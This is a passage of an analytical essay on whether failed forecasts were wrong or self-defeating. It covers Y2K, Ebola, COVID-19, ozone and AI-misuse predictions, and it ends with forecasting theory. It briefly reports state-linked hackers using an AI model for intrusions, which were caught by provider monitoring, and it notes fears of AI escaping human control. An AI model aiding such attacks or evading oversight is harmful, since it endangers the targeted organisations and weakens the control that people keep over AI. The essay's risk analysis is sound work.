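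This makes the countries a poor control group. Quiggin replies that if late starters could use everyone else's work, Australia should have started late. That may be right for Australia, but not every country could have started late, since somebody had to pay for the tools first.

Even so, the comparison is useful, because some systems that nobody had fixed did fail, and those failures show roughly how bad things could get. The Senate committee's list for Italy, which it could not fully verify, includes courthouse computers in Naples and Venice and a court system in Bari that erased its data for 1999. In the worst British case, a laboratory system used in nine hospitals miscalculated mothers' ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received the wrong test results. The error came to light when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.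 Repairs prevented other failures. In 1998 a Swedish utility tested its nuclear reactor's computers by setting them forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.

The Y2K bug was real and many of the repairs were useful, but the forecasts of general collapse were probably wrong, because badly prepared countries did not collapse. Analysts had already lowered one part of those forecasts, the expected failure rate of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment), before 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but after tests in the last quarter of 1999 they expected 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times fewer. EUISS counts Y2K as a successful warning, which seems fair for the programmers' warnings about payrolls and reactors but much too generous for the predictions that civilisation would end.

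### The figure for a world that acts

Some forecasters publish two figures, one for what will happen if people do nothing and one for what will happen if they act. This is good practice because readers can check at least one figure whatever people do.

During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections both with and without further action, so nobody can accuse it of inventing the condition afterwards. The projections, for Liberia and Sierra Leone, appeared in September 2014 in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. The one that made the headlines was about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without further action or changes in behaviour, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases, according to CDC's *Questions and Answers*. The other projection, which got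 less attention, was that the epidemic would be nearly over by the end of January if, by late December, about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated and the dead were buried safely, as Charles River's *Sobering Ebola forecasts from the WHO, CDC* summarises it. The CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, was already optimistic that the worse projection would not come true, according to International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014).

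The second projection did well in Liberia, which had only a handful of new cases a week by late January, while Sierra Leone still had dozens. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimates that between mid-October and 21 December the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, fell well below 1 in Liberia but stayed around 1.9 in Sierra Leone. An epidemic shrinks only when this number is below 1. The three worst-hit countries, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, eventually reported about 28,600 cases.

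A correct "with action" figure is still weak evidence if a rival theory predicts the same outcome. Someone who believed the epidemic was about to end on its own would also have expected it to be nearly over by January. To rule out that explanation, we need to know whether isolating patients stopped the epidemic.

The CDC's model had projected about 23,000 reported Ebola cases in Liberia by 31 October if nothing changed, but the country reported 6,525. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) estimates that treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases between 23 September and 31 October, about a seventh of the difference. Care in community centres, safer burials and people's own caution must explain the rest, unless the original projection was too high. The estimate can't show whether it was, because it comes from the same model.

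Other modellers had doubts at the time. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, found some evidence by the end of October that growth in Liberia was slowing. Three weeks later Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, pointed out that different models gave different answers for Liberia.

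The CDC's own account, *Ebola in West Africa*, calls the model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the American and global response. This is plausible, although agencies tend to judge their own reports favorably. The same account says that, in the model, the number of cases at the peak roughly tripled for every month that isolation and treatment were delayed. This result would make a better test than the headline figure, because districts began isolating patients at different times and researchers can check whether the late ones had much higher peaks. The theory that the epidemic burned out by itself gives no reason to expect this pattern.

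### Where action came late

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published a model of the COVID-19 epidemic in Britain. According to an article in The Conversation that spring, the model projected that if the virus spread unchecked, half a million people would die and the country would need 30 times as many intensive care beds as it had. With the best combination of milder measures, such as isolating the elderly and closing schools, about 250,000 would die and hospitals would still need eight times their capacity. Within days the government abandoned its milder strategy for much stricter measures. When the lead author, Neil Ferguson, then lowered his forecast of deaths, sceptics said he had admitted he was wrong. He replied that he had lowered it because of the new measures, and that his estimate for Britain without them had not changed.

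Nobody could check that estimate in Britain, but people could check the chain of events it relied on by looking at northern Italy, which was about ten days ahead of the rest of Europe. Infections there were doubling every few days, a share of the patients needed intensive care, the beds were running out, and patients whom a ventilator might have saved were dying. Doctors were choosing which patients to treat. In the province of Bergamo, more than six times as many people died in March 2020 as in a normal March.

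The outbreak in Bergamo was much better evidence for choosing between the theories than a quiet year. If COVID-19 had been no worse than seasonal flu, as some sceptics held, an outbreak that severe would have been close to impossible.

Events in northern Italy could not confirm the figure of half a million, however, because a real mechanism can still stop earlier than a model assumes. That projection, for an unchecked epidemic, assumed that people would go on mixing as usual while the hospitals filled up, which the Imperial team itself called unlikely. Many people would have stayed at home without an order, so the government's measures saved fewer lives than half a million minus the actual deaths, even if the model was otherwise perfect. But the sceptics' case is no stronger. Britain recorded more than 200,000 deaths from COVID-19 despite lockdowns and vaccines, which makes the projection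 of 250,000 with partial measures look reasonable.

The choice of places to examine matters. Some commentators cited the low death rates in South Korea and Singapore as evidence that the virus was mild. As The Conversation's article points out, those countries had acted early and kept the pressure on their hospitals tolerable. One would expect low death rates there if the virus was mild, but also if it was dangerous and the precautions worked.

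### A model of the world without the action

Sometimes no place can serve as a comparison. Everyone on Earth shares the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy it. EUISS credits "a ban on chlorofluorocarbons in 1987" with halting the damage. The agreement governments reached in Montreal that year only required them to halve production, and the full ban came later, but the credit is probably deserved. To show this, someone has to work out what would have happened to the ozone layer without the agreement.

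Atmospheric scientists tell the two apart by running a model twice. First they enter the amounts of CFCs that industry released and check that the model reproduces the measured ozone levels. Then they run it again with CFC production growing as if governments had never agreed to limit it. When a team led by NASA scientists did the second kind of run in 2009, the simulated world lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

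The first run is essential, because modellers can get any disaster they like from a model that nobody has compared with the real world. The ozone model also has an advantage over epidemic models, because chemists can measure in a laboratory how fast chlorine destroys ozone, and forecasts don't change that rate. The main things modellers have to guess about people are how quickly they would have increased their use of CFCs and whether industry would have switched to something else anyway. In a model of Ebola or COVID-19, people's behaviour affects every step of the calculation, so a wrong guess about it can make the whole result wrong.

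### Did the theory work before anyone believed it?

Harel prefers to avoid imaginary worlds. His "sanity check" on any claim that a forecast defeated itself is to look up the theory's record from before people believed it, which a scientist can do even years later.

The CDC's Ebola model allows a rough version of this check. Besides the figures for January, the agency projected about 8,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 30 September. It released the report on 23 September, too late for any response to change that count much. The World Health Organization's counts for the two countries at the start of October add up to about 6,300, so the projection was more than a quarter too high. Reporting from Liberia was patchy that month, so this isn't conclusive. But errors in a growth rate compound, so part of the much larger gap at the end of October was probably ordinary forecasting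 error. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the difference between the agency's September estimates and its later ones to the many actions taken in between, but that can only be part of the explanation if the model was already overestimating cases.

One of his own examples suggests a partial answer. A physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who hears this invents a way to stop it. The collision would have been unique, but the theory behind the forecast had already predicted the asteroid's motion successfully, so nobody would doubt that the danger had been real. A theory's other successful predictions can thus make its forecast of a one-off event credible, even if the event is prevented. This doesn't help a forecaster whose theory covers only the one event.

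The check is also easy to skip when the story is appealing. Harel's definition of a self-defeating prediction requires an earlier, correct prediction from the same theory, but he mentions none for the snow leopard, which he calls a clear case. In his account, scientists expected the snow leopard to go extinct, conservationists responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped listing it as endangered. Better counts of leopards could also have changed the listing.

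### Mockery and credit

One mistake is to mock a warning as wrong when the harm was avoided because people heeded it. Nils Gilman has suggested calling this the "retroactive risk fallacy". The sceptics who jeered at Ferguson made this mistake when they compared a forecast for a country that did nothing with the deaths in a country that had locked down.

The second mistake is to assume that any failed forecast prevented the harm it predicted. Correcting the first mistake removes the critic's evidence against the forecast without providing any evidence for it. In the example of the two theories, a quiet year lowers belief in A from 50 percent to 49 percent. The Cox committee's forecast of AIDS cases in Britain could easily be mistaken for a successful warning, but it was too high mainly because the committee overestimated how many people already had the virus.

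Officials have reasons to treat a wrong forecast as a warning that worked. As Quiggin describes it, a manager before 2000 who recommended repairing everything ran little risk, because the repairs could be credited if nothing went wrong. One who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure and, in the United States, might be sued. Afterwards, the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center said that the hard work of millions of people had "averted that crisis" (USINFO, 2000). Officials also suggested that their programmes had helped the countries that had failed to prepare. By this reasoning, a quiet night showed that the programmes had worked, whether it was in America or in an unprepared country such as Italy. Quiggin later wrote in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory", and that included the sceptics.

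People can avoid mistaking a warning that worked for a wrong forecast, or the reverse, by deciding beforehand what evidence would count against their view. The consultancy Gartner, which had done much to spread concern about Y2K, unintentionally made this possible when it estimated that 35 percent of the failures would come during 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent over the rest of that year. Quiggin notes that nobody reported a critical system failure during 1999, even though many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had already begun their 2000 financial year. Anyone who took Gartner's figures seriously could have lowered the forecast for January in time to save some money.

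## What followed the published forecasts of AI misuse?

Forecasts of AI misuse usually start from a demonstration that a program can do something harmful, such as write a convincing scam email or copy a politician's voice. The forecaster then predicts that criminals will soon do the same. The prediction may fail because the program does the job no better than older tools, or because criminals have no use for it. It is self-defeating only if it fails because the demonstration alarmed people into taking precautions.

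### Can it, how well, and does anyone?

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. They ask three things about an AI system and a particular misuse of it:

1. Plausibility: is the system capable of the misuse, even once?
2. Performance: is it good enough at the job to be worth an attacker's while?
3. Observed use: are people already misusing it in this way?

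Testers usually check whether a misuse is plausible before a system's release by red-teaming, or trying to misuse the system as an attacker would. A single success shows that the misuse is plausible, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might reveal an unnoticed ability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

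A successful demonstration of misuse may not mean much unless it shows that AI gives an attacker an advantage over whatever they would otherwise use. In 2023 a chatbot suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to students at MIT, and the exercise caught the attention of policymakers. But nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with Google, and later studies that made such comparisons had more mixed results. In one experiment that did include a comparison, researchers sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, so a lobbyist could probably fake public opinion this way.

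Observed use covers what people do with the system, who they are and how often they do it. Forecasters often get these wrong even when they are right about the technology. In the 1980s American analysts worried that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. Observation can mislead too, because criminals try to avoid it and the ones who get caught may not be typical.

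Goldstein and Sastry designed the framework to estimate how likely a misuse is, but it also helps explain why a predicted misuse never happened. Criminals would have ignored a system that was no better than existing tools, with or without a warning. If the system was much better and plenty of people wanted to use it, but the misuse still didn't happen, precautions become the more likely explanation.

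### The 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first broad survey of how people might deliberately misuse AI. It had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so its forecasts ran to February 2023.

Most of the forecasts in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation" are conditional. The paper describes the attacks its authors expect "if adequate defenses are not developed", but it gives no probabilities and never defines "adequate". Someone defending the forecasts could therefore claim they were right whether or not the attacks happened, by judging the adequacy of the defences after the fact. In one of the paper's scenarios, which has not happened, a bomb inside a cleaning robot kills a German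 finance minister. The authors write that the scenarios are "not intended to be definitive forecasts".

Four of their expectations are specific enough to check. One was about spear phishing, in which a criminal researches a victim and writes a personal message to trick them. This works better than generic spam but takes skilled labour, so criminals had to choose between quality and quantity. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken that trade-off, and thought attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language. They were right. In an experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), 54 percent of people clicked on a link in a message that an AI system had researched and written. Messages from human experts did equally well, while generic spam got 12 percent. But ordinary criminals had no good tool for this until about the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three months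 before the end of the five years the forecast covered.

The timing of the prediction about voices was more accurate. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" said there was "no obvious reason" why copies of a person's voice could not become indistinguishable from the real voice. In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany. The paper also said that chatbots might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake.

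AI-assisted hacking took much longer. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62 percent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Its authors knew of no documented case, and the first well-documented large-scale case came in 2025. Either most of the respondents were wrong about the date, or the early attacks escaped notice.

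The last of the four was realistic fake video of political leaders. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was poorly made and fooled few people, but anyone can now make a much better one.

| Expectation in 2018 | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal phishing messages on a large scale | Possible, but good tools had only just appeared | Common, and as effective as messages by experts |
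| Fraud with copied voices | A few known cases | Common, and now includes fake video calls |
| AI that finds and exploits software flaws | Mostly experiments | Attacks on companies and governments |
| Realistic fake video of leaders | Crude examples | Easy to make, with little proven effect on elections |

If anyone acted because of the report, it was most likely OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT and where three of the authors worked. The report suggested studying whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the full version in case people used it for fake news, spam or impersonation. The report can't be the only cause of that decision, because some of the people who acted on the warning had also helped write it and would probably have been cautious anyway.

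GPT-2 is also a rare case in which the precaution was later removed. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and no wave of misuse followed. The danger of GPT-2 seems to have been overestimated. The model could write passable fake news, but people who wanted fake news already had cheap ways to get it.

Another early precaution targeted deepfakes. The word dates from late 2017, when Reddit users began sharing pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in. Reddit and other sites cracked down, and Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed the spread at least somewhat. Even if it did, by 2019 the company Deeptrace had counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic.

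All four of the attacks expected above happened, so the 2018 forecasts were not self-defeating, at least in those cases. The warnings may have delayed the attacks that came late, but the simpler explanation is that the technology was not yet good enough. Criminals adopted each kind of attack fairly soon after it became cheap and easy.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. In January that year the World Economic Forum, drawing on a survey of experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, citing AI and the coming elections. Many politicians and journalists went further and predicted large numbers of deepfakes. They could point to Slovakia, where a fake recording of an opposition leader discussing how to rig the vote had spread two days before the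 2023 election. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording was the reason.

These predictions were mostly warnings, few of them with numbers, and companies and governments acted on them quickly. On 16 February 2024 twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised to develop ways to detect and label deceptive AI content about elections, but did not commit to banning or removing it. South Korea banned election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. In the United States, the number of states with laws on election deepfakes rose from five to about twenty during 2024.

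One American warning was itself a misuse of AI. Just before the New Hampshire primary in January, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. Biden won the primary easily. Within three weeks of the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on robocalls covered AI voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million.

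The predicted flood of AI election misinformation did not come. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation on elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 viral pieces of AI content during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 election deepfakes collected worldwide by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive. Some of these were satire, and others came from campaigns that used AI openly, for example to translate a speech. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

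The best evidence that precautions worked comes from the companies' reports of refused requests. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election, and Meta reported 590,000 such refusals for its own image generator. These numbers show that many people wanted pictures of politicians, but most of them probably wanted a joke, and the determined ones could use other tools. X had signed the accord, yet from August its users could use the chatbot Grok to make images of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris that other companies' products refused to make. Grok therefore provides a rough comparison case, as unprepared countries did for the year 2000 bug. If refusals elsewhere had been preventing a lot of effective deception, it should have appeared through Grok. People did make a great many pictures with it, but most were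 obviously fake.

Some of the new laws also came too late to explain the result. A federal judge blocked most of one California law in October, a few weeks after the governor signed it, because it probably violated the right to free speech. South Korea's ban was in force, but officials still found 129 illegal deepfakes in less than three weeks. They could remove these, so the law may have done some good there.

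On balance, the danger to the 2024 elections was overestimated more than it was prevented. Forecasters correctly predicted that anyone would be able to make a convincing fake, but they were wrong about how much this would add, because political liars already had edited clips, false captions and plain assertion, and their audiences did not demand better evidence. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the forecast was plausible but failed on performance.

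This conclusion covers only one year and the content that researchers could see. Fact-checkers see little of what people send in private messages, and video generators have improved greatly since then. The conclusion also leaves out the use of deepfakes to humiliate people, especially fake pornography of female politicians, which may have driven some women out of public life without affecting any election result.

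### AI-assisted cyberattack

Official forecasters have been more precise about hacking. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts reserve that phrase for probabilities of about 95 percent or more. In the year to August 2025 the centre dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents, up from 89 the year before. The forecast looks correct, but nobody knows how much of the increase was due to AI.

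In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, described a clearer case. Hackers who it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic discovered this by monitoring its users. Hackers who run a model on their own computers aren't monitored in this way, so similar cases could easily go unrecorded.

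Anthropic responded to the danger by restricting access. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos. This gives defenders a chance to find flaws before attackers do. It is hard to say how many attacks this prevents, because attackers who give up leave little trace.

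The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so the precaution reduced the gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which lets other people train it further. Still, few precautions against misuse come with a measurement of what would have happened without them, even if this one measures skill and not harm.

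### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over machines that run PHP in August 2026. The attack combined two flaws and needed no password. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and a small group spent about ten weeks repairing PHP in secret. They changed around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

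According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), other researchers had already found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem. Leaving it unfixed was in effect a forecast that the flaw would stay harmless because it was too hard to exploit. That forecast held for about two years, until researchers had a better model to help them. The capability elicitation problem applies to old software as much as to new AI systems.

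The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, the day before the planned release of the patches. Reference numbers for them then began to appear on forums with a severity score of 10, the maximum, though the official score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own working attack. The foundation released the emergency patches on 21 October, and many people in the industry expected attackers to use AI to work out how to exploit the flaws before most websites had installed the patches.

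Their warning had a precedent. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* reports that in July attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, roughly 90 minutes after the emergency patch came out. An equally fast attack on a flaw in PHP, which is even more widely used, would have been a catastrophe.

People acted on the warning at once. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. The largest hosting companies had received the fix in advance, and others hurried to install it.

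Attackers also moved quickly, and the chief executive of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large part of the internet, counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day. But *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any successful attacks. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency, said that in planning for the release "we were expecting a much faster track of the attackers".

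Some attacks did then succeed. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. It gave federal agencies until that Thursday to install the patches (Constantin, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, 2026). Attackers also stole password data from a European government body, apparently using AI agents (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026). A group with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers, again with help from AI (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026).

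These incidents were serious, but they were not the mass break-in that people had feared. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* on 27 October that this had apparently not happened, although the number of successful attacks was still unclear. By then critics were already faulting the people who had raised the alarm. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

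Whittaker, who had expected a wave of attacks, gives much of the credit to the secret repair work. The fix reached the companies with the most servers before attackers had the details, which probably protected many of those servers. He also thinks everyone was lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

Hunt (2026), who runs a well-known service that tells people whether their passwords have leaked, doubts in *Weekly Update 527* that precautions made the difference. Hunt points out that the internet is full of abandoned websites. If the flaws had been easy to use, attackers would have taken over those sites whatever precautions everybody else took. This is a good argument, of the same kind as Quiggin's about Italy and the year 2000 bug.

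An abandoned website often sits on a hosting company's server, so if the company installed the patch, the site was protected even though its owner did nothing. Firewalls such as Cloudflare's protect careless customers as well as careful ones. But these protections can't account for everything, since many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, as Arghire (2026) noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The WordPress flaw was so easy to exploit that millions of attempts in a day should have compromised thousands of those servers.

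The forecast of immediate mass attacks was probably too high, mainly for the reason Caspers gave. Building an attack was difficult, though a team at the security startup Tolmo built a working one in less than a day. The forecasters seem to have been right about what skilled attackers could do but to have overestimated how many would manage it. They also had the wrong attacker in mind. They feared that criminals would hit everyone at once, but the best-documented victims were government networks, and one of the suspected groups had links to a state.

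Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches, so somebody outside the group had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. If Calif had kept quiet, or nobody had believed its warning, Black October would not have happened, but those attackers could have gone on using the flaws against most of the world's websites for months, and the year might have been much worse.

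The danger remains. Millions of servers were still unpatched at the end of October, and on 23 November *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that reopens the same attack route.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports the resignation. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, while judging current models to be low-risk. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon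 Musk backed him.

These warnings cover more than misuse. People who fear extinction from AI mostly worry about systems that escape human control, though they also worry about deliberate attacks. The warnings also took different forms. Hubinger made a forecast, Coxon gave a warning, and the company leaders called for action in a way that implied a warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report with 25 others, set out what he wanted governments to do. The 2018 report had asked policymakers to work closely with researchers. The new plan would require AI companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. Governments could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would make a company with a much stronger model wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before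 using it to help build the next one.

In November nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued five AI developers in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The groups cite the companies' own warnings as evidence, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He may be right about who would benefit, but that has little bearing on whether the danger is real, since companies can also profit from true warnings.

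In early December the plan was still a proposal, and it is much too soon to say whether the warnings will prevent anything. Waiting won't help much, because nobody would be left to credit Hubinger if humanity went extinct, and a quiet decade, like a quiet year, is weak evidence against a small risk. Someone who considers a 10 percent and a 1 percent risk of extinction by 2036 equally likely should still give the 10 percent figure about a 48 percent chance of being right if humanity survives until then.

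Smaller predictions are easier to check. If strong models are becoming dangerous, outside testers should find abilities that worry them before release, and evaluators should sometimes recommend a delay. If they test successive generations of models and find no such abilities, the case for the warnings gets weaker, whatever precautions governments have taken by then. At present, outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when it starts using that model to build the next one. They could not check even the proposed waiting period without the evaluators.

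## Can a forecast be accurate if people act on it?

A forecaster could try to allow for people's reaction in advance, but the reaction changes with the figure published. In the earlier example about cloned voices, publishing a 60 percent chance of large thefts frightened banks into dropping their voice checks, which cut the chance to 35 percent. If the forecaster had published 35 percent instead, fewer banks would have been alarmed enough to drop the checks, and the real chance would have been higher than 35 percent.

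The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. But in *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is at least one figure that will come true if published, even though everybody reacts to it.

### The theorem of 1954

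Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could predict correctly in private, so any difficulty had to come from publication. Their example was the price of a commodity, but the argument also works for a probability. It relies on the reaction function, which gives the actual risk for each level of risk a forecaster might announce.

Suppose there is some risk that criminals will use AI to shut down a national payment network next year. If forecasters announce no risk at all, nobody takes precautions and the risk is 30 percent. Each percentage point that they announce prompts enough precautions to cut it by a quarter of a point:

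actual risk = 0.30 − 0.25 × announced risk

A forecaster who announces 30 percent will be wrong, because people respond with precautions that lower the risk to 22.5 percent. Announcing 22.5 percent is also wrong, because people then take fewer precautions and the risk is about 24.4 percent. But if the forecaster announces 24 percent, the risk is 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.24, which is 24 percent. This forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

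To see why such a figure has to exist, imagine a square graph with the announced risk along the bottom and the actual risk up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. The reaction function in the example is a straight line that starts at 30 percent on the left edge and slopes down to 5 percent on the right. A second line rises at 45 degrees from the bottom left corner to the top right. It contains every point at which the announced risk and the actual risk are equal, so a forecast is self-consistent wherever the reaction function meets it. The proof has three steps:

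1. If the forecaster announces 0, the actual risk cannot be lower than that. The reaction function therefore starts on or above the 45-degree line.
2. If the forecaster announces 100 percent, the actual risk cannot be higher. The reaction function therefore ends on or below the line.
3. If the reaction function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it cannot get from one side of the line to the other without meeting it.

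The first two steps require the forecast quantity to be bounded, which a probability always is, and the third requires continuity. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the risks of fraud, hacking and biological attack, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Herbert Simon applied the same theorem to election polls in the same year.

When the reaction is self-defeating, as here, there is only one self-consistent forecast, because the falling reaction function crosses the rising 45-degree line only once. A self-fulfilling reaction can produce several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run. With the paper's reaction function, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all be correct once readers had reacted. The 10 percent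 forecast is the best one to publish because it makes a bank run least likely.

### Finding the right figure

The theorem shows that a correct figure exists but does not identify it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. The correct figure depends on that level of belief. If only half of the defenders in the payment example took forecasts seriously, each percentage point of forecast risk would cut the actual risk by an eighth of a point instead of a quarter, and the self-consistent forecast would be 26.7 percent. If a forecaster assumed full belief and published 24 percent, the actual risk would be 27 percent.

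That error is small because the reaction is gentle. Whatever the level of belief in this example, the correct figure lies between 24 and 30 percent. Most real forecasts of misuse are much less precise than that, so a forecaster facing a gentle reaction can mostly ignore the problem.

Trial and error also works when people react mildly. A forecaster who starts at 30 percent, and each year announces whatever risk the last announcement produced, will publish 22.5 percent, then 24.4, then 23.9, and will soon settle at 24. Suppose instead that people react six times as strongly, so that the actual risk is 60 percent minus one and a half times the announced risk, and never below zero. The self-consistent forecast is still 24 percent, but the same forecaster would miss it by more each year, going from 30 percent to 15, then to 37.5, then to 3.75, and would end up alternating between 0 and 60. This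 is a problem because people react most strongly to the forecasts that matter most.

Palacio-Vera is more hopeful about situations that repeat. In his model, some people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they think everyone else will take it. They revise their expectations after each mistake. He finds that if enough people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. This seems reasonable for traffic, but it is less reassuring for someone forecasting the first AI-assisted attack of a new kind, because there are no earlier attacks of that kind to learn from.

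In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets in which traders face uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses a very narrow class of data.

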